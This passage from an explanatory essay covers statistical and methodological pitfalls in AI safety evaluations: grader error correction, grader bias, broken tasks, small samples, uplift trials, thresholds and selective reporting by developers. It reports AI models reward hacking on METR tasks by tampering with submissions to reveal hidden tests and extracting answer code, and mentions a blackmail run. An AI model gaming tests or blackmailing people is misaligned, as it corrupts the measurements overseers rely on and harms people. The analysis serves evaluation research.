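The first term counts correct flags and the second counts false ones. Suppose 2% of a model's answers are harmful, and the grader catches 80% of harmful answers and passes 95% of harmless ones. For 1,000 answers, the results would be as follows.

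| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The observed rate is 6.5%, more than three times the true rate, and only 16 of the 65 flags are correct. The grader judges about 95% of the answers correctly, but harmless answers are so much more common than harmful ones that most of the flags are on harmless answers.

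To recover the true rate, the evaluator solves the formula for p:

p = (observed rate + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Here that gives (0.065 − 0.05) / 0.75, or 2%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for screening tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to model graders. The correction works only if s + c is greater than 1, meaning the grader does better than guessing.

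This grader's uncorrected rate overstates harm when the true rate is below 20%, which makes a fairly safe model look more harmful than it is. Above 20%, it understates harm, so a dangerous model looks safer than it is. For example, if 60% of the answers were harmful, the grader would flag only 50%.

The evaluator has to estimate s and c from answers that people have also labelled, and small errors in these estimates can greatly distort the result when harm is rare. If the team believes that c is 95% when it is really 97%, the grader would flag about 4.5% of the answers and the formula would return an impossible −0.6%. If c is really 93%, the formula would return 4.6%, more than double the true rate. Measuring c to within two points takes about 450 labelled harmless answers. Lee and colleagues advise against splitting the labelling equally between the two kinds of answer by default. In this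 example, most of the labelling should go to harmless answers because errors on those affect the result most.

A person could read all 65 flagged answers and remove the 49 false flags, but this would not catch the four harmful answers that the grader passed. A random check of 100 of the 935 passed answers would probably find none of the four.

### When the grader's errors differ between models

Labelling is expensive, so evaluators may want to measure s and c once and reuse them for every model. Lee and colleagues show that reusing them is valid if the grader's errors depend only on whether an answer is truly good or bad. Adversarial tests violate that condition, as the uneven accuracy on Llama and Gemma shows.

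Suppose models A and B both give harmful answers 2% of the time. The grader passes 95% of A's harmless answers but only 90% of B's, perhaps because B discusses dangerous subjects in more technical language before declining to help. The grader therefore flags 6.5% of A's answers and 11.4% of B's. If the evaluator corrects both results using the grader's error rates on A, the estimated rate of harmful answers is 2% for A and 8.5% for B.

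The models are equally safe, but the correction widens the measured gap between them from 4.9 points to 6.5 because the formula divides by s + c − 1, which is 0.75 here. With a poor grader, s + c − 1 might be 0.1, and the corrected gap would be ten times the uncorrected one.

A grader can also distort a comparison by recognising one system's good answers more often than another's. In an example from *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), a revised system's true success rate rises from 63% to 65%. If the grader recognises 90% of the old version's successes but only 87% of the new version's, the measured score falls by a quarter of a percentage point. Adding more test questions would not reduce this error.

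Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much larger reversal in real data. Gemma 3 12B's true score on a set of biology questions was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. The grader, Mistral Large, was much worse at judging Gemma's answers, with an s + c − 1 of 0.09, against 0.38 for Qwen's. Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points, so the wrong ranking would have looked statistically significant.

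Measuring the grader's error rates separately for each model removes the false confidence but does not always correct the estimate. In this case, the standard formula then gave an interval too wide to be useful. Another method, which starts from the human labels and uses the grader only to refine them, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at about 15 points. Fiedler recommends publishing the grader's error rates for each model and weakening the claim when those rates are high or differ widely between models. That seems right, since no formula can recover much from a grader that barely distinguishes good answers from bad.

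Reusing a grader's error rates across models can still work well. Jain and colleagues assumed that each grader's error rates were the same for every model. Using human labels for five models, they estimated scores with a maximum error of 1.2 points. An evaluator can test the assumption by labelling a small sample of each new model's outputs.

### Separating grader effects from model effects

A grader that is equally strict with every model does less damage to a comparison than one that is strict only with some. UK AISI has developed a statistical model that separates the two. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, treat each score as a sum:

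score = baseline + grader effect + model effect + grader-by-model effect

The grader effect is how lenient or strict a grader is on average. The model effect is how well a model scores across all graders. The last term is how unusually generous or harsh a grader is towards one particular model. In this invented example, human experts and a model grader score the same answers from 1 to 10.

| | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
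|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Grader built on model A | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The grader's scores average 5 and the experts' average 6.5, so the grader is 1.5 points stricter. Strictness alone would lower both models' scores equally and leave A's lead at 1 point. The grader gives A a 2-point lead, and the extra point is a grader-by-model effect that looks like self-preference. Without the experts' scores, the evaluator could not tell whether A was 2 points better or the grader was favouring it.

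Real scores also vary by chance, so the method gives a range of plausible values for each effect. Going from 8 to 9 may take a bigger improvement than going from 3 to 4, so the method estimates a continuous underlying score and the cut-off points that divide it into grades. Evaluators can add terms for the question or the length of the answer. They can also treat human and model graders as two groups, to see whether one group is stricter overall and which individual graders stand out.

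The method can show why graders disagree. In one of the paper's examples, a standard measure of agreement is below zero, or worse than chance. Agreement rises substantially once Dubois and colleagues remove each grader's average strictness, because the graders had mostly been using different parts of the scale. Evaluators can adjust for that, whereas random disagreement would call for a clearer rubric or better graders.

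The paper's examples all use simulated data, so they demonstrate the method but don't show how large these effects are in real safety tests. The calculation also can't show whether the experts or the grader is right. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* advises checking a grader on the specific task it will grade, which means paying for at least some human labels each time.

### Broken tasks, wrong keys and undeserved credit

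Some grading errors come from the task itself. OpenAI lists wrong answer keys, ambiguous prompts, missing files, unreliable services and scoring rules that require details the task never mentioned. These faults mostly lower scores, which in a capability test makes the model look safer than it is. For example, a key that accepts only one exact value will fail a correct analysis whose result varies slightly from run to run.

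CORE-Bench Hard, a Princeton benchmark, tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. Princeton's results page for *Claude Code*, a harness from Anthropic, lists an automatic score of 78% for Claude Opus 4.5. Aigazine reports that human reviewers raised it to 95%. The benchmark's page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, attributes the model's success partly to the new harness and partly to the correction of a few grading errors, and declares the benchmark solved. The harness was the same before and after the review, so the 17-point increase came from grading alone.

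Regrading only one model can distort comparisons with others. Aigazine compares the regraded 95% with 62% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the 62% is an automatic score. When the same program grades both models, the gap is 16 points instead of 33. The same grading errors may have lowered Sonnet's score too.

Undeserved credit has the opposite effect. For example, reward hacking roughly doubled METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.4 until reviewers caught it. METR runs each task six times and reviews suspicious runs, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. AI models and keyword searches flag some of these runs, staff flag others by hand, and several people check the flagged runs before METR settles the scores. Any successful hack that nobody flags still counts as a success, so even a corrected estimate may be too high.

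METR (2026) published three estimates for a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which depended almost entirely on how METR scored the model's cheating. The model had tampered with intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests and, on another task, extracted source code that gave the expected answer.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
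| Discard | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as successes | over 270 | none given |

METR's standard practice is to count the runs as failures, but this may understate ability, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Discarding them left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for finding answers instead of working them out. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It reasonably concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, but it based this mostly on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend rather than on this test.

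Choosing which runs to review can also bias scores. Corrections can only raise a score if reviewers recheck just the failures, or lower it if they recheck just the successes. Evaluators can avoid this by reviewing random samples of both, under the same rules for every model.

### Human graders as the standard

Most of these checks treat human judgment as correct, an assumption that Lee and colleagues state explicitly. If human raters are right about 90% of answers, a perfect grader would agree with them only 90% of the time, while a grader that copied all their judgments, including the mistakes, would agree 100% of the time.

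An average agreement score can hide whether a grader's errors fall on clear cases or on cases where human raters disagree. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) proposes grouping answers by how much the human raters agreed, then comparing the grader in each group with a human rater left out of the panel. For example, if raters are unanimous on 70 of 100 answers, a grader that matches the majority on all 70 and on 15 of the other 30 scores 85%. A second grader that matches it on 60 of the 70 and 25 of the 30 also scores 85%, but only the second gets clear cases wrong.

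*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) cites research in which GPT-4 agreed with the human consensus more often than individual raters did, and concludes that strong model graders do at least as well as people by this measure on subjective tasks. This is a good argument for using them to predict which answers people will like, but a weaker one for using them to judge safety, because human votes can themselves depend on superficial features. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), simple predictors that used only the surface form of answers reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. A grader could therefore agree with people partly because both respond to the same irrelevant cues.

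The same paper proposes a test that depends less on overall human ratings. A valid grader should keep its verdict when an edit leaves the relevant quality unchanged, and change it when a small edit alters that quality. Adding an apology to harmful instructions shouldn't change the verdict, but removing the one step that makes them work should. A grader that ignores both edits would look stable if the evaluator tried only the apology. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns that reliability statistics calculated without correct labels don't measure the grader's own accuracy, because they partly reflect which answers the evaluator chose.

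The reliability of human graders depends on what their labels are used to show. People can usually tell whether a model complied with a request. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reviewed 90 of its hired labellers' assignments and found 95% agreement on whether a response was harmful. But its rubric counted a response as harmful if the model tried to help, even if the instructions would fail in practice. That standard is sound for testing whether safeguards held. The labels would overstate the danger if someone took them as evidence that the model gives working instructions.

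Evaluators can check an exploit by running it against a copy of the target and confirming that it used the intended flaw. Laboratory protocols are harder to check, so evaluators have to rely on specialists' opinions. If three of five specialists think a protocol would work, the evaluator should report the split, because recording only "works" would hide how uncertain the specialists were.

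## Small samples, weak baselines and unclear thresholds

A set of correct grades can still support a wrong judgment, most simply because there are too few of them. Suppose a model fails a hacking task ten times out of ten. If each try is independent and succeeds with probability p, the probability of this is (1 − p)^10. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

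Ten failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%. A hundred failures in a row lower that limit to about 3%. Beyond about 30 tries, dividing 3 by the number of tries closely approximates the limit, so an evaluator who wants to show that a rate is below 1% needs about 300 straight failures.

These limits are less comforting when the attacker can also retry. At a 26% success rate, an attacker with ten tries has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. For any n, if an evaluator sees no successes in n tries, an attacker with n tries may still be very likely to succeed. To show with the same confidence that the attacker's overall chance is at most 5%, the evaluator needs about 58 times as many tries as the attacker has, or 584 for an attacker with ten. At $10 a run, the cost of UK AISI's capped hacking runs, that is about $6,000. That many runs would be infeasible for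 a test that needs people in a laboratory.

### Why related tasks count for less

Evaluators can get a hundred results cheaply by writing ten hacking challenges around each of ten software flaws. But a model that doesn't understand a flaw will probably fail all ten challenges built on it, so the hundred results carry less information than a hundred unrelated ones. Survey statisticians estimate the loss with this formula:

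effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of results, m is the number in each group, and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The hundred results carry as much information as about 18 independent ones if ρ is 0.5, and as ten if ρ is 1. A model that fails all hundred challenges could have a true success rate of up to roughly 15% in the first case and 26% in the second, compared with 3% if the results were independent.

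If a model fails every challenge, an evaluator can't estimate ρ from its results, because they are all the same. The estimate has to come from other models that solve some of the challenges. Where possible, writing challenges around new flaws is better than adding variants of the old ones.

### A trial that found no significant difference

Small samples cause a different mistake in uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a task with AI help than without it. Researchers call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one so large. A small trial can easily miss a real difference, so a result that isn't significant doesn't rule out a dangerous difference. To support the claim that there isn't one, evaluators have to decide how large a difference would be dangerous and then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies below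 that threshold.

The largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory illustrates the problem. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers, and 76 to use the internet only. Everyone first had a four-hour lesson in using AI, then up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks. Participants had to work out their own methods, and the staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group each came from.

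The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. In the table, P is the probability of a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.759 |
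| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | 0.025 |

The percentages in the top row represent four and five people. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The two rows on growing cells show that "significant" can mean little. The benefit is almost the same size in both, but it is significant at the usual 5% level only when the analysis leaves out the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions. Leaving them out also weakens the comparison, because the people who stay in one group may differ from those who stay in the other.

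Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. A trial of about 150 people would have had a 90% chance of detecting that difference. Given the 6.6% success rate in the internet group, they calculate that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would raise the rate to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would raise it to about 17%. Detecting the doubling with 90% probability would take roughly 450 people in each group.

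The trial is more informative about the difference in percentage points. A standard calculation from the same counts puts the effect of AI on the success rate between a drop of about 10 points and a gain of about 7. That is good evidence against the 15-point gain that biologists and expert forecasters had predicted. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) reports that some of them lowered their estimates of the risk, which is reasonable. But the trial is poor evidence against a doubling of the success rate, which would mean about 13 successes instead of 7 if 100 determined novices attempted the tasks.

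Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped somewhat. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 recorded steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. They also warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, since newer models and better tools could help novices more. But a real attacker would also have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which the participants didn't have to do.

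### Which people, under what conditions

The planned trial went wrong because nobody knew how well novices would do without AI. Evaluators need this kind of human baseline for most claims about danger, and the baseline score depends on the participants' skill and incentives, the time limit and the tools allowed. Suppose again that a model solves 12 of 40 hacking challenges and the threshold is the skill of a cybersecurity apprentice. The apprentices' scores below are invented.

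| Conditions for the apprentices | Average solved | Verdict on the model |
|---|---|---|
| One hour, no internet | 9 | Above apprentice level |
| One day, usual tools | 16 | Below |
| One week, usual tools, a bonus for each solution | 24 | Far below |

The model is the same in every row, but a weak baseline leads to a false alarm and a strong one leads to false reassurance. The baseline conditions should match what the threshold is meant to represent. If the concern is that a novice could gain the skills of a working apprentice, the apprentices in the baseline should have the time and tools they have at work.

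In an uplift trial, the baseline is the group without AI. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes a trial in which people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25%, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic's threshold was 2.8 times. If the internet group had scored 22%, the ratio would have been 2.86, above the threshold. Anthropic gives a margin of 13 points for the 63% score, which alone means the ratio could be anywhere from 2.0 to 3.0.

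The control group's score also limits how high the ratio can go. If the people without AI had scored more than 36%, the AI group could not have reached 2.8 times their score even with perfect plans, so choosing a highly skilled control group could make any model pass. Anthropic did not rely on the 2.53 ratio. It gave Opus 4 its stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out the need for them.

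Comparing a model directly with experts can mislead in the other direction. According to METR, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Participants in the laboratory trial could use o3, yet both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Experts wrote the test questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Novices don't always get a model's full performance, even on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert data, but the models alone often did better than the novices using them.

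There is also a dispute about whether novices are the right people to study. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI will help experts first and that this matters more for the most serious risks. METR agrees that researchers should start piloting trials with experts, but expects them to be much harder because experts are difficult to recruit and success is hard to define when the task is to invent something new. Until such trials exist, a reassuring result from novices is weak evidence about how much AI would help a trained team.

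### Thresholds with more than one meaning

A precise score is of limited use if people disagree about the threshold it has to reach. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as rewritten in February 2026, included a threshold for AI that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic acknowledges on its page about the policy that this could be read as doubling either the rate at which AI improves or researchers' productivity. The two could differ greatly, because a researcher who works twice as fast may still have to wait for computing power. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant the rate of improvement.

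A threshold can also sound clear in ordinary speech but leave evaluators unsure what would meet it. Anthropic asked its staff whether Claude Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. Such a researcher writes code, but also decides what to work on, remembers last month's failed experiment and asks colleagues for help. Two people who agree about everything the model can do could still disagree about whether it could replace that researcher.

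### What developers use when tests saturate

A saturated test is one on which the best models score so highly that it no longer separates them or rules out danger. An easy test can reassure evaluators only while models fail it, and a pass doesn't show that a model can do the dangerous task. METR says that many biology benchmarks became saturated in this way in 2025.

The same thing had happened to most of Anthropic's tests of AI research ability by February 2026. Opus 4.6 scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one set. On another set it scored 0.613, and Anthropic would have ruled out equivalence to an entry-level researcher only if the score had been below 0.6. The task designer had chosen 0.6 by judgment, so a difference of 0.013 means very little in itself. But Anthropic could no longer use the test to rule out equivalence, and it relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.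 It reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold, and it judged the risk of a catastrophe from automated research to be very low.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk and that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey's most serious fault was that the lowest probability staff could choose for the drop-in replacement was "unlikely", defined as below 50%. All 16 respondents could have thought the chance was 40% and still have given the most reassuring answer available.

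The survey's wording may have pushed answers in the same direction. It told staff that their answers would help decide whether the model needed a higher safety level, and it asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. Anthropic then contacted only the five people who had initially given an answer other than "unlikely", and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations. It had no reason to think Anthropic had applied strong pressure, but noted that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than in a survey.

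One of the five respondents never answered the question directly, but Anthropic counted that person among those who thought the model fell short. METR also doubted that staff could accurately judge AI's effect on their work. In an earlier METR trial, programmers believed AI tools had sped them up when the tools had slowed them down. A larger survey would help only partly, because colleagues who use the same model for similar work are likely to make the same mistakes.

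METR had two further objections that no survey could resolve. Anthropic had treated AI research as an early warning for automation in other sciences without justifying that assumption. Anthropic had also ruled out full automation only, although AI could greatly speed up research while people still chose the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating any dangerous field. This was a sound basis for a judgment in May, but the months of public use had not yet happened when Anthropic released the model. METR says it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report.

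Anthropic responded mostly in correspondence, telling METR that the missing respondent "was clearly answering something different". METR published a second version of its review, expecting Anthropic to correct the report by disclosing the missing answer and saying that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the model's tools. Neither correction addresses the 50% option. Anthropic had already conceded in February that ruling out the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like", so it also published a separate report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work, a report the policy required only for models past the threshold.

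Later staff surveys are no easier to interpret. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* reports that 1 of 18 people surveyed about Claude Mythos Preview thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher. That doesn't imply a 6% probability that it could, because that person may have seen something the other 17 missed or used a looser definition. Productivity estimates have the same weakness. Staff put the gain from Opus 4.6 at anywhere from 30% to 700%. Anthropic said Mythos Preview made its staff about four times as productive, but Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that it is unclear what the company meant by productivity.

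### How gaps in testing delay a warning

Saturation leaves developers without tests for abilities around and above the threshold, where they need them most. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models the effects of such gaps mathematically. The model assumes that all dangers lie on a single scale from mild to severe, and that evaluators use the highest level they detect as their estimate. It also assumes that tests never give false positives, so any error makes the estimate too low.

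Each part of the scale has a test sensitivity, r, which is high where evaluators have many good tests. When an AI system's true level of danger has reached y, the chance that evaluators still haven't noticed it crossing a threshold T is

chance of a miss = e^(−S)

where S is the total sensitivity between T and y, or the area under r. Every stretch of well-tested scale above the threshold gives evaluators another chance to notice.

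In the paper's illustration, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and systems advance by one unit per period. With a constant sensitivity of 0.5, S is 2.5 by the time a system reaches 10, and evaluators miss the crossing about 8% of the time. If they have few tests for anything above 6, and sensitivity there drops to 0.1, S is only 0.9 (0.5 from the first unit above the threshold and 0.4 from the remaining four), and the chance of a miss rises to e^(−0.9), or about 41%. Quadrupling the sensitivity between 5 and 6 would lower that chance to about 9%, so good tests just above the threshold can largely make up for having few tests higher up.

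Evaluators who put all their effort into testing for the most severe dangers know little about systems below the threshold, and in the illustration they notice a crossing about one period later. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the effort between these tests and tests near the current level of ability.

The numbers are illustrative, and the assumptions behind them limit what can be concluded. A single scale can't show that a system is advanced in hacking but well behind in biology. Real tests also produce false positives, for instance from lenient grading. The calculation gives the delay in units of AI progress, so the delay in months depends on how fast models improve. Four new frontier models came out while the METR staff member and colleagues were running the laboratory trial. METR proposes running at least two such trials a year to check whether the quicker benchmarks are still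 trustworthy.

### How much margin a threshold needs

A developer could compensate for late or uncertain warnings by acting before a model reaches the dangerous level. How early depends on the costs of the two errors. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, R the cost of false reassurance and A the cost of a false alarm. Stronger safeguards are worth having when the expected cost of going without them is greater:

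p × R > (1 − p) × A, which means p > A / (A + R)

If needlessly strengthening safeguards is as bad as missing a dangerous model, the developer should strengthen them when the probability that the model is dangerous passes 50%. If missing a dangerous model is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 5%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The lowest option in Anthropic's survey, "below 50%", would be enough only if the two errors were equally bad. METR suggested adding an option for "below 1%" or letting staff give any percentage.

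For test scores, the same reasoning means comparing the threshold with the top of the interval instead of the score. For the model that solved 12 of 40 challenges, the top of the interval was above the apprentices' 40%. If it had solved 48 of 160 unrelated challenges, its score would still have been 30%, but the top of the interval would have been about 38%. More testing can therefore replace some of the margin.

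It can't replace the part that allows for weak elicitation or future progress. If a larger token budget would add 8 points, as it did in some of UK AISI's hacking tests, the 38% would become 46% and the model would no longer be clearly below the threshold. Developers have found the allowance for progress hard to calculate. An early version of Anthropic's policy required a safety buffer large enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale between tests. Anthropic later admitted that its tests in one field weren't designed to establish this buffer and its techniques couldn't predict it with confidence.

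Bova and colleagues' model roughly estimates how wide the margin should be. If test sensitivity is constant at k, a developer has a 95% chance of noticing that a system has passed a warning line before it advances another 3/k units. With a sensitivity of 2, the line has to be 1.5 units below the dangerous level. With a sensitivity of 0.5, it has to be 6 units below, which is impossible when the dangerous level is at 5, so a more cautious warning line can't compensate for tests that weak.

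A very low threshold also has a drawback that the model leaves out because it has no false positives. If every new system crosses the threshold, the developer learns nothing from the crossing and may be responding to a false alarm each time. METR advises developers to build safeguards before a trial shows that they are necessary, and to refine them in use so that they wrongly block fewer scientific questions. That lowers A, and a developer that loses little from a false alarm can act on much weaker evidence.

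## Selective reporting and redaction

A developer can test a model well, grade the results correctly and compare them with a sensible threshold, but still mislead people by what it chooses to publish. Selective reporting means publishing part of the evidence in a way that leads readers to a different conclusion than all of it would. It has four forms, which the invented model from earlier can illustrate. That model solved 12 of 40 hacking challenges, or 17 with a better harness, when apprentices averaged 16. In another invented test, it also took full control of a simulated company network in 2 of 10 attempts.

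| Practice | What the developer publishes | What readers don't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Omitting a test | Both challenge scores | The model twice took over a network |
| Choosing the most favourable run or variant | 12 out of 40 | The better harness got 17 |
| Stating a conclusion without its basis | "Below apprentice level" | The score and the apprentices' average |
| Removing evidence before publication | All the scores, with the account of the network attack blacked out | How the model got in |

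These omissions don't require an intent to deceive, and they misinform the reader just as much without one. The network test may have finished after the writing deadline, and the team with the better harness may have thought of it as an experiment. Whoever wrote the summary may have assumed that everyone knew the apprentices' average. A lawyer may have cut the account of the attack because it described a flaw that nobody had fixed yet.

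Different forms of selective reporting need different remedies. A list of planned tests, written before testing starts, reveals any that the report omits. If the report gives the number of runs and variants, readers can allow for the evaluator having chosen a favourable result. A conclusion needs its score and threshold beside it. Redaction, the removal of evidence before publication, is just another omission unless the developer marks it so that readers can at least see that something is missing.

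Selective reporting can also cause false alarms. A research group exaggerates the risk if it publishes the one run in fifty in which a model blackmailed someone and leaves out the other 49.

### What choosing the best of ten does to a score

Picking the best of several prompts inflates a capability score. Developers also choose between versions of a model, and if they choose by safety score, the version they pick will look safer than it is.

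Suppose a developer trains ten variants that are all equally safe and gives each the same kind of test. Each score is the true value plus a chance error, whose typical size is the standard error. If Φ(z) is the chance that one error falls below z standard errors, the chance that all ten do is Φ(z)^10. The middle of the range for the best score is where this equals 50%:

Φ(z) = 0.5^(1/10) ≈ 0.933, which gives z ≈ 1.5

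The average is almost the same, at 1.54. The winner's score is therefore about one and a half standard errors too high, even though the winner is no better than the other nine.

Suppose a developer tests ten variants of a model on 400 harmful requests, and each variant's true refusal rate is 90%. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400), or 1.5 percentage points, so the best of the ten will score a little over 92% on average. If the developer requires 92% for release, a variant chosen in advance would pass by luck about 10% of the time, but at least one of the ten would pass about two-thirds of the time. The developer then publishes a score implying that the model helps with 8% of harmful requests, when it helps with 10%.

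The inflation is smaller if the variants tend to make the same mistakes or if some really are safer than others. It falls to about 1.1 standard errors if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, or if the true differences are as large as the chance ones. A larger test also helps. With 4,000 requests, the best of ten equally good variants would score only about 0.7 points too high. The inflation grows slowly as variants are added, from about 0.6 standard errors for the best of two to about 2 for the best of 27 and about 2.5 for the best of 100.

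Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking people to vote between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that a few large companies could privately test many unreleased variants there and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. The researchers also entered identical copies of one of their own models, and the copies received different scores.

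LMArena, which runs the ranking, accepted some of the criticism. It had already tightened its rules that month, because Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation and released a different one. After the paper came out, LMArena agreed to change how it chose which models people voted on. It refused to publish the scores of private variants, arguing that the public couldn't use those models. But readers need to know how many losing variants there were, even if they can't use them, to judge how much of the winner's score is luck. The problem may be worse for safety scores, because a score in a system card usually doesn't change after publication, while votes cast after a release gradually dilute the luck in LMArena's ranking.

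### Conclusions without thresholds

The best-known criticism of developers' reporting is Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). It criticizes weak elicitation, but its more basic objection is that companies published strong results and announced that their models were not dangerous without explaining how the results supported that conclusion.

For example, OpenAI gave its o3 model four tests of biology knowledge and troubleshooting but didn't say what score would have shown that a model could give novices meaningful help with known biological threats. It described the first test as close to saturated, and o3 matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of giving such help, but not there yet.

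OpenAI likewise did not say what success rate would count as sufficient in its hacking tests. It argued that its models could not "sufficiently succeed" in professional-level challenges, yet its Deep Research system solved 70% of them.

Anthropic sometimes left out test results. It reported that Claude Opus 4 had "generally higher performance" than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated networks, but gave no score. Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of the three. When Anthropic released Sonnet 3.7, it wrote that it no longer considered one biology test valid for ruling out danger because the model scored too well. It used the test again for its next models without repeating the warning.

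Stein-Perlman acknowledged that the companies may have had good, unpublished reasons for some of these decisions. Some results also need little explanation. Google DeepMind gave no threshold for its hacking tests, but the scores were low enough to suggest that its models weren't dangerous. A missing threshold matters most when a score is high, because the case for safety then depends entirely on where the threshold lies.

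Changing a threshold can mislead readers almost as much as leaving it out. Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons between its February and August 2026 risk reports. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the old wording covered AI that could "significantly help" people trying to cause harm, while the new wording covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In August, Anthropic wrote that its models might give such people significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold. The new definition may be better, since the old one was vague. But a reader who saw "below the threshold" in both reports could easily think nothing had changed. Anthropic could have prevented this by judging the August models against both versions.

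To measure how much evaluators disclose, Angulo and colleagues have since audited 21 documents released by seven organisations and 20 papers about evaluations. Only 13% of these 41 documents reported elicitation budgets, even though the STREAM reporting standard covers them. None addressed all five types of contamination that Angulo and colleagues identified.

The exact figures are uncertain because the two people who classified the documents often disagreed. Their chance-corrected agreement on individual items ranged from 0.00 to 0.35, with a median of 0.21. When one person repeated the work, agreement between the two attempts was 0.84, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. The two people disagreed mostly about whether an item applied to a document, and much less about what the document contained. One of the least reliable items was contamination acquired during a test, which weakens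 the finding that nobody covered all five types. The finding on budgets is more reliable because the rate stayed below 25% in every group of documents, as the researchers had predicted before they began. But the audit measured only what evaluators wrote down, and some may have set sensible budgets without mentioning them.

### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is the clearest recent case, because an outside evaluator read both the public version and a private one. The dispute concerns how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) sets out the two conditions for the relevant capability threshold, which Anthropic calls "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". First, Anthropic must observe or expect its models to be improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before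 AI contributed much to the research. Second, the increase must plausibly come from AI automating the work rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

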